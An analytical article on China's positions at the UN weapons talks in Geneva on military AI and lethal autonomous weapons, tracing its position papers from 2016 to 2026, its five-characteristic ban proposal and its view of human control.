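# China's diplomatic positions on military AI and lethal autonomous weapons

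## The December 2021 position paper and its setting

China has set out its views on the military use of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly in papers and statements to the United Nations weapons talks in Geneva. It holds that weapons must stay under human control, and it offers to ban a narrowly defined class of autonomous weapons while each state regulates the rest. It would also negotiate a binding treaty on such weapons "when the conditions are mature", as its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said at the UN in October 2025. The most general statement of these views is a short paper on military AI that Li Song, then China's disarmament ambassador, presented on 13 December 2021. Chinese officials have reused its wording since.

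### The Geneva talks

Li addressed the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty adopted in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause needless suffering to soldiers or strike civilians indiscriminately. The prohibitions are in protocols attached to the convention. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists five protocols, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. By July 2023, 126 states had joined the convention. Any member may propose a further protocol, so a treaty on autonomous weapons could take that form. Every five years the members hold a review conference, and Li spoke on the opening day of the sixth.

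The members decide by consensus, which in UN disarmament practice means that no state formally objects. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, distinguish this from unanimity, because a government can let a text pass and put its reservations on record. China did so in July 2023, when it and ten other states complained that a UN report on cyber security included language on international humanitarian law, which China regularly invokes in its papers on military AI. But any one member can stop a text by formally objecting, so each effectively holds a veto.

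This rule rests more on custom than on law. Elvira Rosert, writing for the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH in *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), recounts that delegates adopted the convention without a vote in 1980 because they could not agree on how to vote. The UN's legal office advised in 1995 that members remained free to choose another procedure, and Rosert proposes a two-thirds majority. Because the consensus rule let some members block bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, supporters negotiated those treaties outside the convention.

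The CCW is a safe place for China to negotiate because China can block any protocol it opposes. The United States and Russia can do the same, and Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, describes great powers in general as reluctant to accept limits. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), reports that China favours the CCW because the major powers take part. This is a reasonable argument for the venue, since a ban might change little if the states that build the weapons don't join it.

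Since 2017, states have used a Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group) to discuss in detail whether autonomous weapons need new rules. The group cannot make law. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to draft, by consensus, elements of an instrument without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding.

Its subject is lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) gives the common description of LAWS as weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. States have not agreed on a definition and disagree over individual words. India, Japan and Singapore would count only systems that perform all three functions, while most other states think that "select" already covers "identify" and that the extra word narrows the scope. In 2025, China,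 Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping "lethal". Most states wanted to drop it because the rules might otherwise not cover a weapon that injures people or destroys property without killing.

No treaty deals specifically with such weapons, so they fall under the general law of armed conflict, known as international humanitarian law (IHL). IHL requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions before and during an attack. These duties call for judgement, for which a commander is legally accountable. A machine that picks its own targets puts both the judgement and the accountability in doubt, so the debate came to centre on human control. In 2019 the expert group agreed that people must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred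 to machines". The principle does not specify how much a person must do. Austria and Pakistan hold that IHL already requires human control and judgement, whereas the United States regards them as useful guidance on complying with the law.

### What China asked of states

The Chinese foreign ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), which Li presented, deals with military AI as a whole. The word "autonomous" does not appear in the English version. The paper contains a preamble on shared security and then eight appeals, each on one subject. The appeals fall into three strands with rather different purposes.

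The paper begins with strategic security, where China asks states, "especially major countries", to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, to refrain from seeking "absolute military advantage", and to prevent miscalculation and escalation. Under military policy, it asks them never to use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony, and it opposes using an advantage in AI to undermine another country's sovereignty or territorial security. In the same sentence, China accepts that countries will go on developing advanced weapons and strengthening their "legitimate defense capabilities". China therefore objects to a rival's dominance without limiting its own modernisation. The paper does not explain how to tell a legitimate capability from a bid for absolute advantage.

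The next four headings concern safety and responsibility, and they come closest to the expert group's agenda:

- **Law and ethics.** States should ensure that new weapons comply with IHL, try to reduce collateral casualties, prevent misuse, and observe "national or regional ethical norms".
- **Technological security.** They should make AI more reliable and manageable, protect data and restrict its military use. Here too is the sentence that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control", with efforts to ensure that people can suspend them at any time.
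- **Research and development.** States should restrain themselves, build human-machine interaction into a weapon's whole life cycle, treat humans as finally responsible, set up accountability mechanisms and train operators.
- **Risk management.** They should regulate military uses by tier and category, avoid premature use of technologies with potentially serious consequences, study the risks and limit proliferation.

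Much of this is ordinary good practice, and a military could adopt most of it without giving up a weapon.

On rule-making, China calls for open, multilateral talks among governments, companies and researchers, leading to a "universal international regime" and norms based on broad consensus. It does not say whether the regime would be a treaty.

The third strand, opposition to technology restrictions, appears under the last heading, international cooperation. China asks developed countries to help developing ones govern AI. It also objects to "drawing ideological lines or overstretching the notion of national security" and calls for removing man-made barriers in science and technology. The paper names no country, but there were recent examples of such restrictions. On 10 December, three days before Li spoke, the US Treasury sanctioned the Chinese facial-recognition company SenseTime, which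 it accused of enabling abuses against Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The company had been on a US export blacklist since 2019, according to *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021) by the American research organisation CNA. A paper on controlling military AI thus ends with a demand for freer access to the technology. The demand has some basis, since most AI is dual-use and poorer countries have reason to fear exclusion, but it also served China's interests as a country under sanctions.

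China's December 2021 position paper did not define the weapons it covered, so "relevant weapon systems" could mean almost anything. It called for tiered regulation without setting out the tiers. It did not propose a ban, or any reporting duty, inspection or data exchange that would let states check on one another, and it left ethics to national or regional norms.

Some of the 2021 paper's omissions have an innocent explanation. China had already submitted papers on LAWS in 2016 and 2018, and it addressed some of the omissions in August 2022, less than eight months after Li's presentation. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) cites the 2021 paper and proposes prohibiting weapons that have all of five listed characteristics. Like the 2021 paper, it contains no means of verification, and it leaves each country to decide on measures for the weapons that would remain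 lawful.

### How people read it

According to the state news agency Xinhua, Li called the paper China's first proposal to regulate military AI and the first of its kind under the CCW. In remarks quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*, Li emphasized restraint by "great powers". The Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, was blunter in a commentary that China Daily carried as *Tight rein on AI for military use* (2021). It presented the proposals as proof of China's "sense of responsibility as a major country" and accused the United States of using military AI to preserve hegemony. The commentary also went further than the paper by concluding that developing AI for military uses is "the wrong path", since the paper accepts that countries will develop advanced weapon systems.

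Two weeks after the presentation, the technology site The Next Web dismissed the paper as "gibberish" in *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021), because it places no restriction on machines that choose and fire on targets on their own. This objection is nearly right, since the paper's demand for human control would be a restriction only if the term were defined, and in 2021 China had not defined it. The article omits the separate track on LAWS, where China later proposed a ban.

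Others thought China was trying to improve its reputation. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, concluded in *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI* that Beijing wanted to project itself as a responsible international player. People's Daily had said much the same with approval, so that purpose is hardly in dispute, though whether China had other motives is. The analyst Megha Pardhi, quoted by The Next Web, suggested that Beijing might fear falling behind in military AI. If so, the first strand also served a practical purpose, since China would have wanted its rivals restrained.

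*Military AI Governance in East Asia* (Teeratanabodee, 2022) gives a more favourable assessment of the position paper. China's rules for AI had until then been civilian, and Teeratanabodee saw the position paper as a first step towards regulating military AI and as an attempt to have Chinese concerns recognised while global norms were still forming. The second interpretation has proved more accurate, since the position paper regulated nothing inside China's armed forces.

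A more damaging criticism was that China gained the reputational benefits of calling for dialogue without taking part in it. Gregory Allen, a former policy director at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, disclosed in 2022 that the US Defense Department had twice asked the Chinese military to discuss reducing AI risks. Both times, he wrote in *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Chinese side refused to put the topic on the agenda. Allen added that the armed forces belong to the Communist Party, not to the government that runs the foreign ministry, so diplomats in Geneva cannot readily commit them.

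This account comes from a former official of the rival military, and refusing to talk to the Pentagon does not mean refusing to talk to everyone. The structural point has also weakened a little, because by November 2023 a uniformed officer was repeating the diplomats' language, though that is much easier than negotiating over it. Jiang (2023) reported in *China's Defense Ministry calls for 'prudent and responsible' approach to AI* that the ministry's spokesman, Senior Colonel Wu Qian, had urged major powers to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI. In the Chinese transcript in Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI*, Wu adds that relevant weapons should always remain under human control.

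Chinese military articles from the same weeks as the paper differ on human control. CNA summarised an article in the armed forces' newspaper that expected machines to take the lead in carrying out operations while humans kept planning, final decisions and top-level control. Writers on a military website argued that drones should be able to act independently if they lose contact with other forces, which is hard to reconcile with a human being able to suspend them at any time. Neither article is doctrine, but both show officers thinking about autonomy in terms of combat advantage.

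### The later papers

China returned to the CCW in November 2022 with the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022), which extends the 2021 paper's ethical language to AI in general. It may have been a sequel to the working paper of that August, in which China had suggested that states write ethical norms first. According to Wang (2022), in *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence*, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman mentioned military affairs among the fields that AI was affecting. The position paper nevertheless added almost nothing on weapons, and its recommendations are civilian, covering privacy, data quality, bias and public education. It also recommends that developers keep AI under human control and gradually make it more verifiable and predictable.

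In October 2023, President Xi Jinping announced the next text, the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Its one sentence on military AI calls for all countries, "especially major countries", to adopt a prudent and responsible attitude. Mako describes the Initiative as stressing human oversight in military applications, but its line on human control sets a duty for research and development bodies in general and does not mention weapons. The Initiative gave presidential backing to a phrase from an ambassador's paper, and the Defence Ministry cited it the following month when a journalist asked about military AI.

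By April 2025 the foreign ministry was advocating a "people-centered approach in military applications of AI" in a submission to the UN. The working paper that China (2025) sent to the CCW's annual meeting, dated 27 November, repeats the principles of "people centered and AI for good". It calls for military AI to help maintain peace, comply with IHL and minimize collateral casualties. Most of the document is about landmines and the convention's future. On LAWS, China backs the expert group, calls the CCW the "most appropriate forum" and hopes for substantive progress "as soon as possible", which is slightly more urgent than its 2021 language. The paper does not mention human control or the binding instrument that China had conditionally supported at the UN a month earlier.

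| Document | Restraint among major powers | Human control | Technology restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position paper, December 2021 | No "absolute military advantage" | Of "relevant weapon systems" | Opposed |
| Ethics paper, November 2022 | None among its recommendations | Of AI in general | Opposed |
| Initiative, October 2023 | "Prudent and responsible" attitude | Of AI in general | Opposed |
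| Working paper, November 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The last row probably has gaps because the document is mainly about other weapons. In February 2026 Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, told an international summit on military AI that countries should abandon "the obsession with absolute military advantage" and always keep relevant weapons under human control, according to the ministry's summary in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

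## Which autonomous weapons China would ban

China would ban only autonomous weapons that are lethal, run without human control from beginning to end, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn to do things that people did not expect. A weapon would need all five characteristics, and few if any existing weapons have them all. China developed this definition between 2016 and 2022, and its first paper on the subject was in some ways the most ambitious.

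### The papers of 2016 and 2018

In December 2016, China told the CCW's fifth review conference that it supported a legally binding protocol on the use of LAWS. In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), China doubted that such weapons could tell soldiers from civilians and said that they could not make proportionate decisions. It also expected that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for their use. China argued that weapons reviews, the legal checks that states carry out on their own new weapons, would not solve these problems because they vary from state to state and their findings are not binding. China's model was the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995, before such lasers had come into use on the battlefield.

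China had not yet defined the weapons it wanted to regulate. It said a definition had to come before any other discussion, and observed that most states denied that such systems existed.

In April 2018, China gave the expert group a paper listing five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Kania (2018) quotes them in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, and China repeated them almost word for word four years later. In 2018 they described LAWS as a whole, so a weapon that lacked any one of them was not a LAWS and fell outside the talks. Kania also noticed that the paper dropped China's earlier support for a protocol. China instead wrote about considering how general legal norms apply.

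On 13 April, a few days after the paper came out, the Chinese delegation announced its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, added China to its list of states calling for a ban, which grew to 26 that week. But the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) reported the same day that it had questioned China, which confirmed that its call was "limited to use only". Under such a ban, states could still develop, produce and stockpile the weapons.

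This account of the limit is second-hand, but China also referred only to use in its 2016 paper and its April announcement. The limit also fits the model China had chosen, the blinding-laser protocol, which bans using and transferring the weapons but not developing or making them. The weakness of such a ban is that an army that already has the weapons can quickly start using them in wartime. As Kania points out, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the day of the announcement. A ban on use alone would not have affected the contest.

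### The 2022 working paper

China presented a fuller proposal at the expert group's session in July 2022, and the UN issued it as an official document on 9 August. China wanted the group to focus on platforms that carry a lethal payload. It argued that the CCW was never meant to prohibit all conventional weapons and that a wider discussion would produce more disagreement and fewer results. It saw no humanitarian concern in autonomy outside what it called the killing chain, such as in a reconnaissance drone.

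The killing chain is the sequence of observation, orientation, decision and action that leads to an attack. China argued that a weapon may be autonomous at some of these links without causing indiscriminate harm. It concluded that states should divide autonomous weapons into two categories, prohibit the unacceptable ones and regulate the acceptable ones. The unacceptable ones have these characteristics:

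1. **Lethality.** The weapon has enough explosive charge, or other means, to kill.
2. **Autonomy.** No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
3. **Impossibility of termination.** Once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
4. **Indiscriminate killing.** It kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. **Evolution.** It learns from its surroundings and expands its own functions further than people expected.

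China would accept highly autonomous weapons as long as they always remain under human control. It said this means that people can use the weapons reliably and suspend them at any time, and that the weapons comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution in international humanitarian law.

The 2022 paper improved on China's 2018 position in one respect. It no longer used the five characteristics to define LAWS, leaving the definition open, and it proposed at least some regulation for highly autonomous weapons that lacked those characteristics. But each country would choose its own measures for these weapons. In 2016 China had dismissed national weapons reviews as too varied to deal with the problem, and the same objection applies to the national measures it favoured in 2022.

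Paragraphs 11 and 12 of the paper are hard to reconcile. Paragraph 12 proposes a legal instrument, again modelled on the ban on blinding lasers, to prohibit weapons with all five characteristics. Yet paragraph 11 introduces the characteristics with wording like "including but not limited to". This could widen the ban to other weapons, such as those with only three of the five characteristics. It could also narrow the ban, because if a weapon must have every characteristic on the list, each addition means fewer weapons qualify.

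When states debated the paper that July, Canada questioned the emphasis on lethality, which it thought could open the door to making and using non-lethal autonomous weapons. China replied that the five features had to be taken together and none could be singled out, so it saw no problem with including lethality, according to *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* (Acheson, 2022). This reply supports the narrow interpretation, but it does not really answer Canada's concern, because requiring all five features would exempt a weapon that lacks a lethal charge. Venezuela made the related point that non-lethal weapons can also be used indiscriminately.

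China also encouraged "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution". This was a fair admission that its criteria were incomplete, since almost any learning system will sometimes behave in ways its developers did not expect, and the paper sets no limit on how much unexpected behavior is acceptable.

### Three weapons under China's test

The table compares three example weapons to show how the two categories work. Two are versions of a loitering munition, a small flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target. Both versions listen for radar signals and dive on the source, attack only radars of a type their operators chose, and use software that does not change in flight. Only one has an abort link, a radio connection through which the operator can call off the attack at any time. The other weapon is hypothetical; it learns as it goes, attacks whatever it meets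 and cannot be recalled.

| Characteristic | Radar-hunter with abort link | Radar-hunter without abort link | Self-learning weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control throughout | No | Arguably | Yes |
| Impossible to stop | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | No | Yes |
| Evolution | No | No | Yes |
| China's category | Acceptable, if it complies with IHL | Neither | Unacceptable |

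The entry is "arguably" because a person launched the munition and chose the kind of target, and China's definition does not specify whether those decisions are part of the task.

The radar-hunter without an abort link fits neither category. It isn't unacceptable, because it attacks only radars and doesn't evolve, but it isn't acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. This gap exists because a weapon escapes China's ban by lacking any one of five characteristics, but must meet several demanding conditions to qualify as acceptable. The self-learning weapon would also fall into the gap if its designers taught it to attack only tanks, even though it would still be lethal, uncontrolled, unstoppable and unpredictable.

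China could close the gap by treating every weapon that people cannot suspend as unacceptable, but it would then have to give up the rule that a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable. It could also argue that some of the weapons in the gap are not LAWS, and in 2026 it made a similar argument.

### Whether the ban would change anything

Critics say that the list describes almost no real weapon and mostly covers what IHL already forbids. The second criticism is correct but understated, because the ban would not make any currently lawful attack unlawful. A weapon must have all five characteristics to fall under China's ban, and one of them is that it kills regardless of its target. Such a weapon can only make indiscriminate attacks, which IHL already prohibits.

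A treaty that repeats existing law can still be useful. It could settle disputes over whether a particular design is indiscriminate, and it could forbid states from building or selling the weapon. But China's 2018 call for a ban covered only use. In 2022 it wrote more broadly of prohibiting "such weapons systems", without mentioning development or production.

Kania observed in 2018 that a weapon would fall outside the Chinese diplomats' definition if it had a failsafe that let people shut it down, limited human involvement, or an ability to tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. Kania contrasted this with a 2011 dictionary of the Chinese military, which defines an artificially intelligent weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. The diplomats' definition would exclude such a weapon, because a weapon that distinguishes its targets does not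 kill indiscriminately. Kania worried that a ban on the extreme case could implicitly legitimise everything short of it.

China would also give up very little under such a ban, because no army has much reason to want a weapon it cannot stop or predict. Kania thought this especially true of the Chinese military, which has a highly centralised command and is reluctant to give even human subordinates much autonomy.

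Other governments' proposals have some of the same weakness. At the July 2022 session, seven European states, including France and Germany, proposed to outlaw lethal systems "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command", which few commanders would want either. But a weapon must meet more conditions to fall under China's ban. An uncontrollable weapon with accurate targeting could fall under the European ban but would escape China's. The draft before the expert group in August 2026 was wider still. As Nigeria described it, the draft would prohibit a system if it is inherently indiscriminate, if people cannot sufficiently anticipate and limit its effects, or if it cannot otherwise comply with IHL. A weapon that evolved beyond human expectations could therefore be unlawful under that draft even if it had not yet attacked anything indiscriminately.

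In interviews with researchers, Chinese delegates to the expert group have rejected the criticism that their proposed ban is too narrow. They argued that technology was advancing so fast that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. This argument has some merit. The blinding-laser protocol shows that states can ban a weapon early, and doing so may be easier before armies depend on it. The list also seems less fanciful than it did in 2018, now that software learns and acts on its own over long periods.

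However, the delegates' reply concerns only one of the five characteristics. If China fears American weapons with no human oversight, its test would do little to stop them, because such a weapon would still escape the ban if it aimed accurately or had an off switch.

China also argues that broad prohibitions would damage countries' legitimate defence and even their right to peaceful technology. Many states share this concern. In August 2026 the African members of the CCW, who want negotiations on an instrument, asked that it not constrain lawful technology for legitimate security needs. India wanted a separate paragraph to protect civilian research. China is also right that autonomy in one part of an attack need not make the whole attack indiscriminate. This is a good argument against banning every weapon with an autonomous function, but a much weaker one for requiring all five characteristics,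 because many bans are possible in between. For example, China could drop evolution from the list and the ban would still not cover air defences or most missiles.

### Paragraph 25 of the 2026 report

The expert group took a different approach in its final report, adopted on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 characterises LAWS by what a weapon can do. Under the chair's draft, quoted by the legal scholar Sari (2026), a system counts as a LAWS if it can find, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in. It does not have to kill indiscriminately or evolve.

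Paragraph 25 sets out which weapons the group is discussing but does not prohibit any of them. Other paragraphs deal with what states may do with these weapons. Comparing paragraph 25 with China's 2022 list therefore needs some care. Its closest Chinese counterpart is the 2018 paper, in which the five characteristics served the same purpose, but paragraph 25 is far broader.

Most of the argument in the last week was about the two sentences of sub-paragraph (a). Under the first, a weapon is still a LAWS even if a human determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. Under the second, a weapon is not a LAWS if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets. An example in the United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) illustrates the difference. In American terminology, a missile is a semi-autonomous weapon when the operator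 picks out one enemy tank and fires at it, but an autonomous weapon when the operator sends it to loiter over an area and find tanks for itself.

According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), China spoke on the paragraph on 31 August and warned against a scope so narrow that it left loopholes or so broad that it held back future technology. It did not want the talks to cover weapons that had long existed or that international law already regulated. It found the general structure useful, including the exclusion in sub-paragraph (a), but asked for two changes.

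China asked the group to delete the opening sentence of sub-paragraph (a), which it considered vague. It feared that the sentence could cover weapons with human intervention, such as missiles. It also asked the group to add that LAWS are designed to kill people and capable of doing so. China agreed with Russia that the text should mention lethality, which China linked to the designer's intention.

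These requests would have greatly weakened the case for covering the radar-hunting munition. Its operators choose a type of radar and the munition finds the individual radar itself, so the sentence China wanted to delete most clearly keeps it within the paragraph. A test based on the intention to kill people might have excluded the munition altogether, even if it killed the radar's crew, because its makers designed it to destroy equipment. In that case, the discussion would no longer have covered the version without an abort link, which fits none of China's 2022 categories.

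Other states shared China's position on lethality. The United States and India wanted the words "with lethal force", and Russia wanted a reference to causing death. India also preferred "designed to", though it said this was not a red line. Switzerland objected that such wording would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had already called the paragraph "workable and principled" and insisted that states not reduce its scope. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, replied to China that removing parts of the paragraph would tear the text apart. He was also hesitant about "designed to".

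Pakistan and the ICRC worried about the opposite risk, that the exclusion would exempt too many weapons. If "a specific group of targets" could mean all tanks in an area, the exclusion would cover the weapons that had prompted the talks. Brazil added that a munition aimed at one specific target might search for it for hours or days while circumstances on the ground changed. It proposed that the operator also be required to determine the time and circumstances of the attack.

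In den Bosch put an interpretation on record shortly before the group adopted the report. According to the United Nations transcript, the words "is capable of" apply to the whole characterisation, and the purpose a weapon was designed for does not matter. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but had not adopted them. A specific group of targets means one that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If the attackers specify only a category and the weapon selects which objects within it to strike, the weapon is still a LAWS. On this interpretation, both versions of the radar-hunter are LAWS when their operators specify only a type of radar.

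China therefore did not get its way on design purpose, and the sentence about potential targets stayed in. It could have blocked the report but joined the consensus. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that China welcomed the report's adoption at a preparatory meeting the following week. China has accepted, at least as a working description, that a weapon can be a LAWS even if people can stop it, it aims accurately and it does not learn. It has not agreed to ban any such weapon. Sub-paragraph (c) also lets states modify the characterisation and exclude particular types of weapon later, so China can raise its objection about missiles again if the talks turn to a binding text.

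## What China means by human control

China uses "human control" mainly to mean that people can stop a weapon and that a person is accountable for what it does. In its papers, China does not ask for a person to approve each attack. In a statement at the expert group's final session, in September 2026, China defended the term "human control" while other states sought weaker wording. In the same statement, it asked the group to loosen most of the measures that would have given the term a definite meaning.

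### Firm and soft requirements

The December 2021 position paper says relevant weapons must be under human control, but it asks governments only to make efforts to ensure that people can suspend them. A government that tried and failed would have done what China asked. The paper also calls for human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life cycle. Almost any design would meet that requirement, since a person who loads a list of targets and presses the launch button is interacting with a machine. The call for operator training is more concrete, but a well-trained operator may still have very little to decide.

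China insists that humans bear final responsibility, but it doesn't specify which humans. A drone swarm has designers, programmers, a commander and an operator. A state could meet the requirement by holding the commander responsible for a strike they had no practical way to prevent.

The 2022 working paper turned the power to suspend a weapon from an aim into a condition for accepting the weapon. But China left the specific measures to each state, so each would judge whether its own weapons met the condition.

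In September 2026 China moved back towards the softer version. The chair's draft listed the ability to deactivate a weapon among the measures of control. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, the Chinese delegate proposed that developers incorporate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed". The delegate explained that capabilities and situations differ, and that some small weapons switch themselves off when they lose their connection. This is a fair point about small drones, but automatic shutdown does not let a person suspend the weapon. "As needed" also lets the developer decide whether anyone should be able to do so, which means that a weapon without an off switch could satisfy China's 2026 proposal even though it would fail its 2022 condition.

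### Three forms of control

People can control an autonomous weapon in at least three ways. They can require it to find a target and then wait for approval. They can let it attack on its own while a supervisor watches and stops it if necessary, which is often called "on the loop" control. Or they can set limits before launch, such as where it may go, how long it may search and what it may attack, and then leave it alone. The table shows how China treats each form of control in its texts.

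| Form of control | Position paper, 2021 | Working paper, 2022 | China's proposals, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A person supervises and can stop the weapon | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| People only set limits before launch | Probably allowed | Not acceptable, but not banned | Allowed where deactivation is not needed |

China has practical reasons for not insisting on human approval. Singapore told the expert group that incoming threats may leave an air-defence system only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack. China wanted the text to keep a sentence stating that human control does not mean constant control, because battlefields vary. China's position on this point is quite ordinary, since Norway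 and Pakistan, which wanted strong rules, also accepted that control need not be constant or direct.

It is harder to say what people must do when they are not in constant control of a weapon. Norway argued that a decision made before launch will not always be enough, because the law requires an attacker to take constant care and reassess when circumstances change. People must then be able to apply any new judgement to the weapon. China's 2022 condition would usually give them that ability, but its 2026 wording might not.

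### One operator and twenty drones

Suppose one operator supervises twenty attack drones. Each drone proposes a strike every two minutes on average, so the operator receives a proposal about every six seconds. A drone fires five seconds after its proposal unless the operator vetoes the strike. The operator needs fifteen seconds to examine the image well enough to tell a military truck from a civilian one.

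The operator cannot finish a single check in time. Even if the drones waited longer, the operator could check only four of the ten proposals that arrive each minute. Most vetoes would be guesses, and an operator who has seen the software get many targets right will probably stop guessing and let it fire.

This arrangement still meets China's requirement that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time, because the operator can stop one drone or all of them. The operator is trained, interacts with the machines constantly and can be held responsible. China's 2022 paper separately requires weapons to comply with IHL, and the swarm might well violate that requirement if its software confuses trucks. But in that case the compliance requirement would protect civilians, and the operator's veto would add little.

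If the drones instead held their fire until the operator agreed, the operator would control every strike, but the swarm could make no more than four properly checked attacks a minute. An army that bought the swarm for its speed would have a strong incentive to let the drones fire unless the operator vetoed the strike.

The power to suspend is still useful for problems that develop over minutes. The operator can ground the swarm if civilians return to the area, a ceasefire begins or the drones start to malfunction. But the power is nearly useless when the drones misidentify a target and strike it within five seconds. To prevent those mistakes, people have to set limits before launch, for example by allowing the drones to attack only armoured vehicles, in an area without civilians, for twenty minutes. With such limits in place, the power to suspend would be a useful backup.

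Pakistan drew a related distinction in the expert group between care, which is a standard of conduct, and capacity, which is an ability to act. It argued that a diligent commander may still lack the means to constrain a weapon. INHR, an organisation that runs expert dialogues on military AI, said in the United Nations session of 31 August that people must also be able to understand and direct a system whose behaviour may change. Its reason was that such a system could remain nominally under human control while pursuing its objective in ways the commander did not intend.

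### "Meaningful human control"

Campaigners and many governments use the phrase "meaningful human control" to exclude arrangements like the five-second veto. In a March 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, Mako defines the phrase as sufficient human oversight, judgement and accountability over a weapon's critical functions, particularly choosing and engaging targets. Mako also attributes the phrase to China, but the Chinese wording quoted in the article is "always under human control", without the word "meaningful".

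The terms that Chinese officials used in 2025 and 2026 do not support attributing "meaningful human control" to China. The foreign ministry wrote of a "people-centered approach" in April 2025. At the military AI summit in A Coruña in February 2026, its representative presented the concept of "human-centered military artificial intelligence", according to the ministry's summary in Geopolitechs. China then made four statements at the Geneva talks between 31 August and the preparatory meeting in September, and the phrase "meaningful human control" appears in none of them. This evidence is limited because the transcripts were generated automatically and only the 1 September statement dealt with control at length. But UNODA lists no Chinese working paper for the expert group's 2026 sessions, so the spoken statements are the best guide to what China wanted there.

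The omission of "meaningful" matters less than it once did. By 2026 the draft referred to "human judgment and control", and campaigners held an event during the September session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. Many states that wanted strict rules accepted the change because the draft also listed specific measures. Those measures now had to set the standard for human control in place of the word "meaningful", and China objected to most of them.

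### The negotiation over paragraph 36

China was on the stricter side of the debate over wording. In March 2026 the United States rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. In August the chair proposed "control and human judgment" as a compromise. Israel welcomed this because the older phrase might suggest continuous human control. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" could mean that a machine controls itself.

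On 1 September China told the group that human control should be the core of the provision and that judgement was already part of control. To help reach agreement, it was willing to return to "human judgment and control", which Pakistan, Mexico and African states preferred.

China was much less strict about the measures. The chair's draft described limits that people could place on a weapon's types of targets, duration, geographical scope and scale of operation. China considered this "quite limiting" and suggested keeping only the types of targets. It argued that armies can meet their legal duties in different ways in different battles, and that no list of measures could be complete.

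Another measure would have allowed only people to make or authorise changes to a weapon's mission parameters. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommended keeping both this requirement and the ability to deactivate the weapon. China feared that the measure would amount to constant human control and would exclude "reliable authorization", apparently meaning permission that people give in advance. This is hard to reconcile with its 2022 concern about weapons that expand their own functions beyond what people expect. The two positions are compatible only if the people who give permission can foresee the changes they are permitting.

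China also objected to a requirement for a "responsible" chain of command. It called the word a subjective judgement but was prepared to accept it. It wanted to delete the detail that followed, because it regarded legal obligations as internal affairs for which there could be no uniform standard.

The ICRC agrees that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but it holds that people must control the weapon's effects in each specific attack. They must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. The ICRC therefore considers what people know before they launch a weapon as well as whether they can stop it, China's main focus.

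In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC therefore urged states to keep the measures as detailed as they were. It also sought two additions that China's papers do not contain. One would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or that use a target profile representing people. The other would restrict the remaining weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus, which is a lawful target while it carries troops but may have returned to civilian use by the time an autonomous weapon strikes.

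The ICRC told the group that the draft set no maximum area or duration, and only required users to be able to impose such limits. This is a good answer to China's objection. A commander who restricts a weapon to tanks knows what it will look for, but not who will be nearby if it searches a whole province for three days. Without some limit on time and place, the commander cannot reasonably anticipate the harm to civilians.

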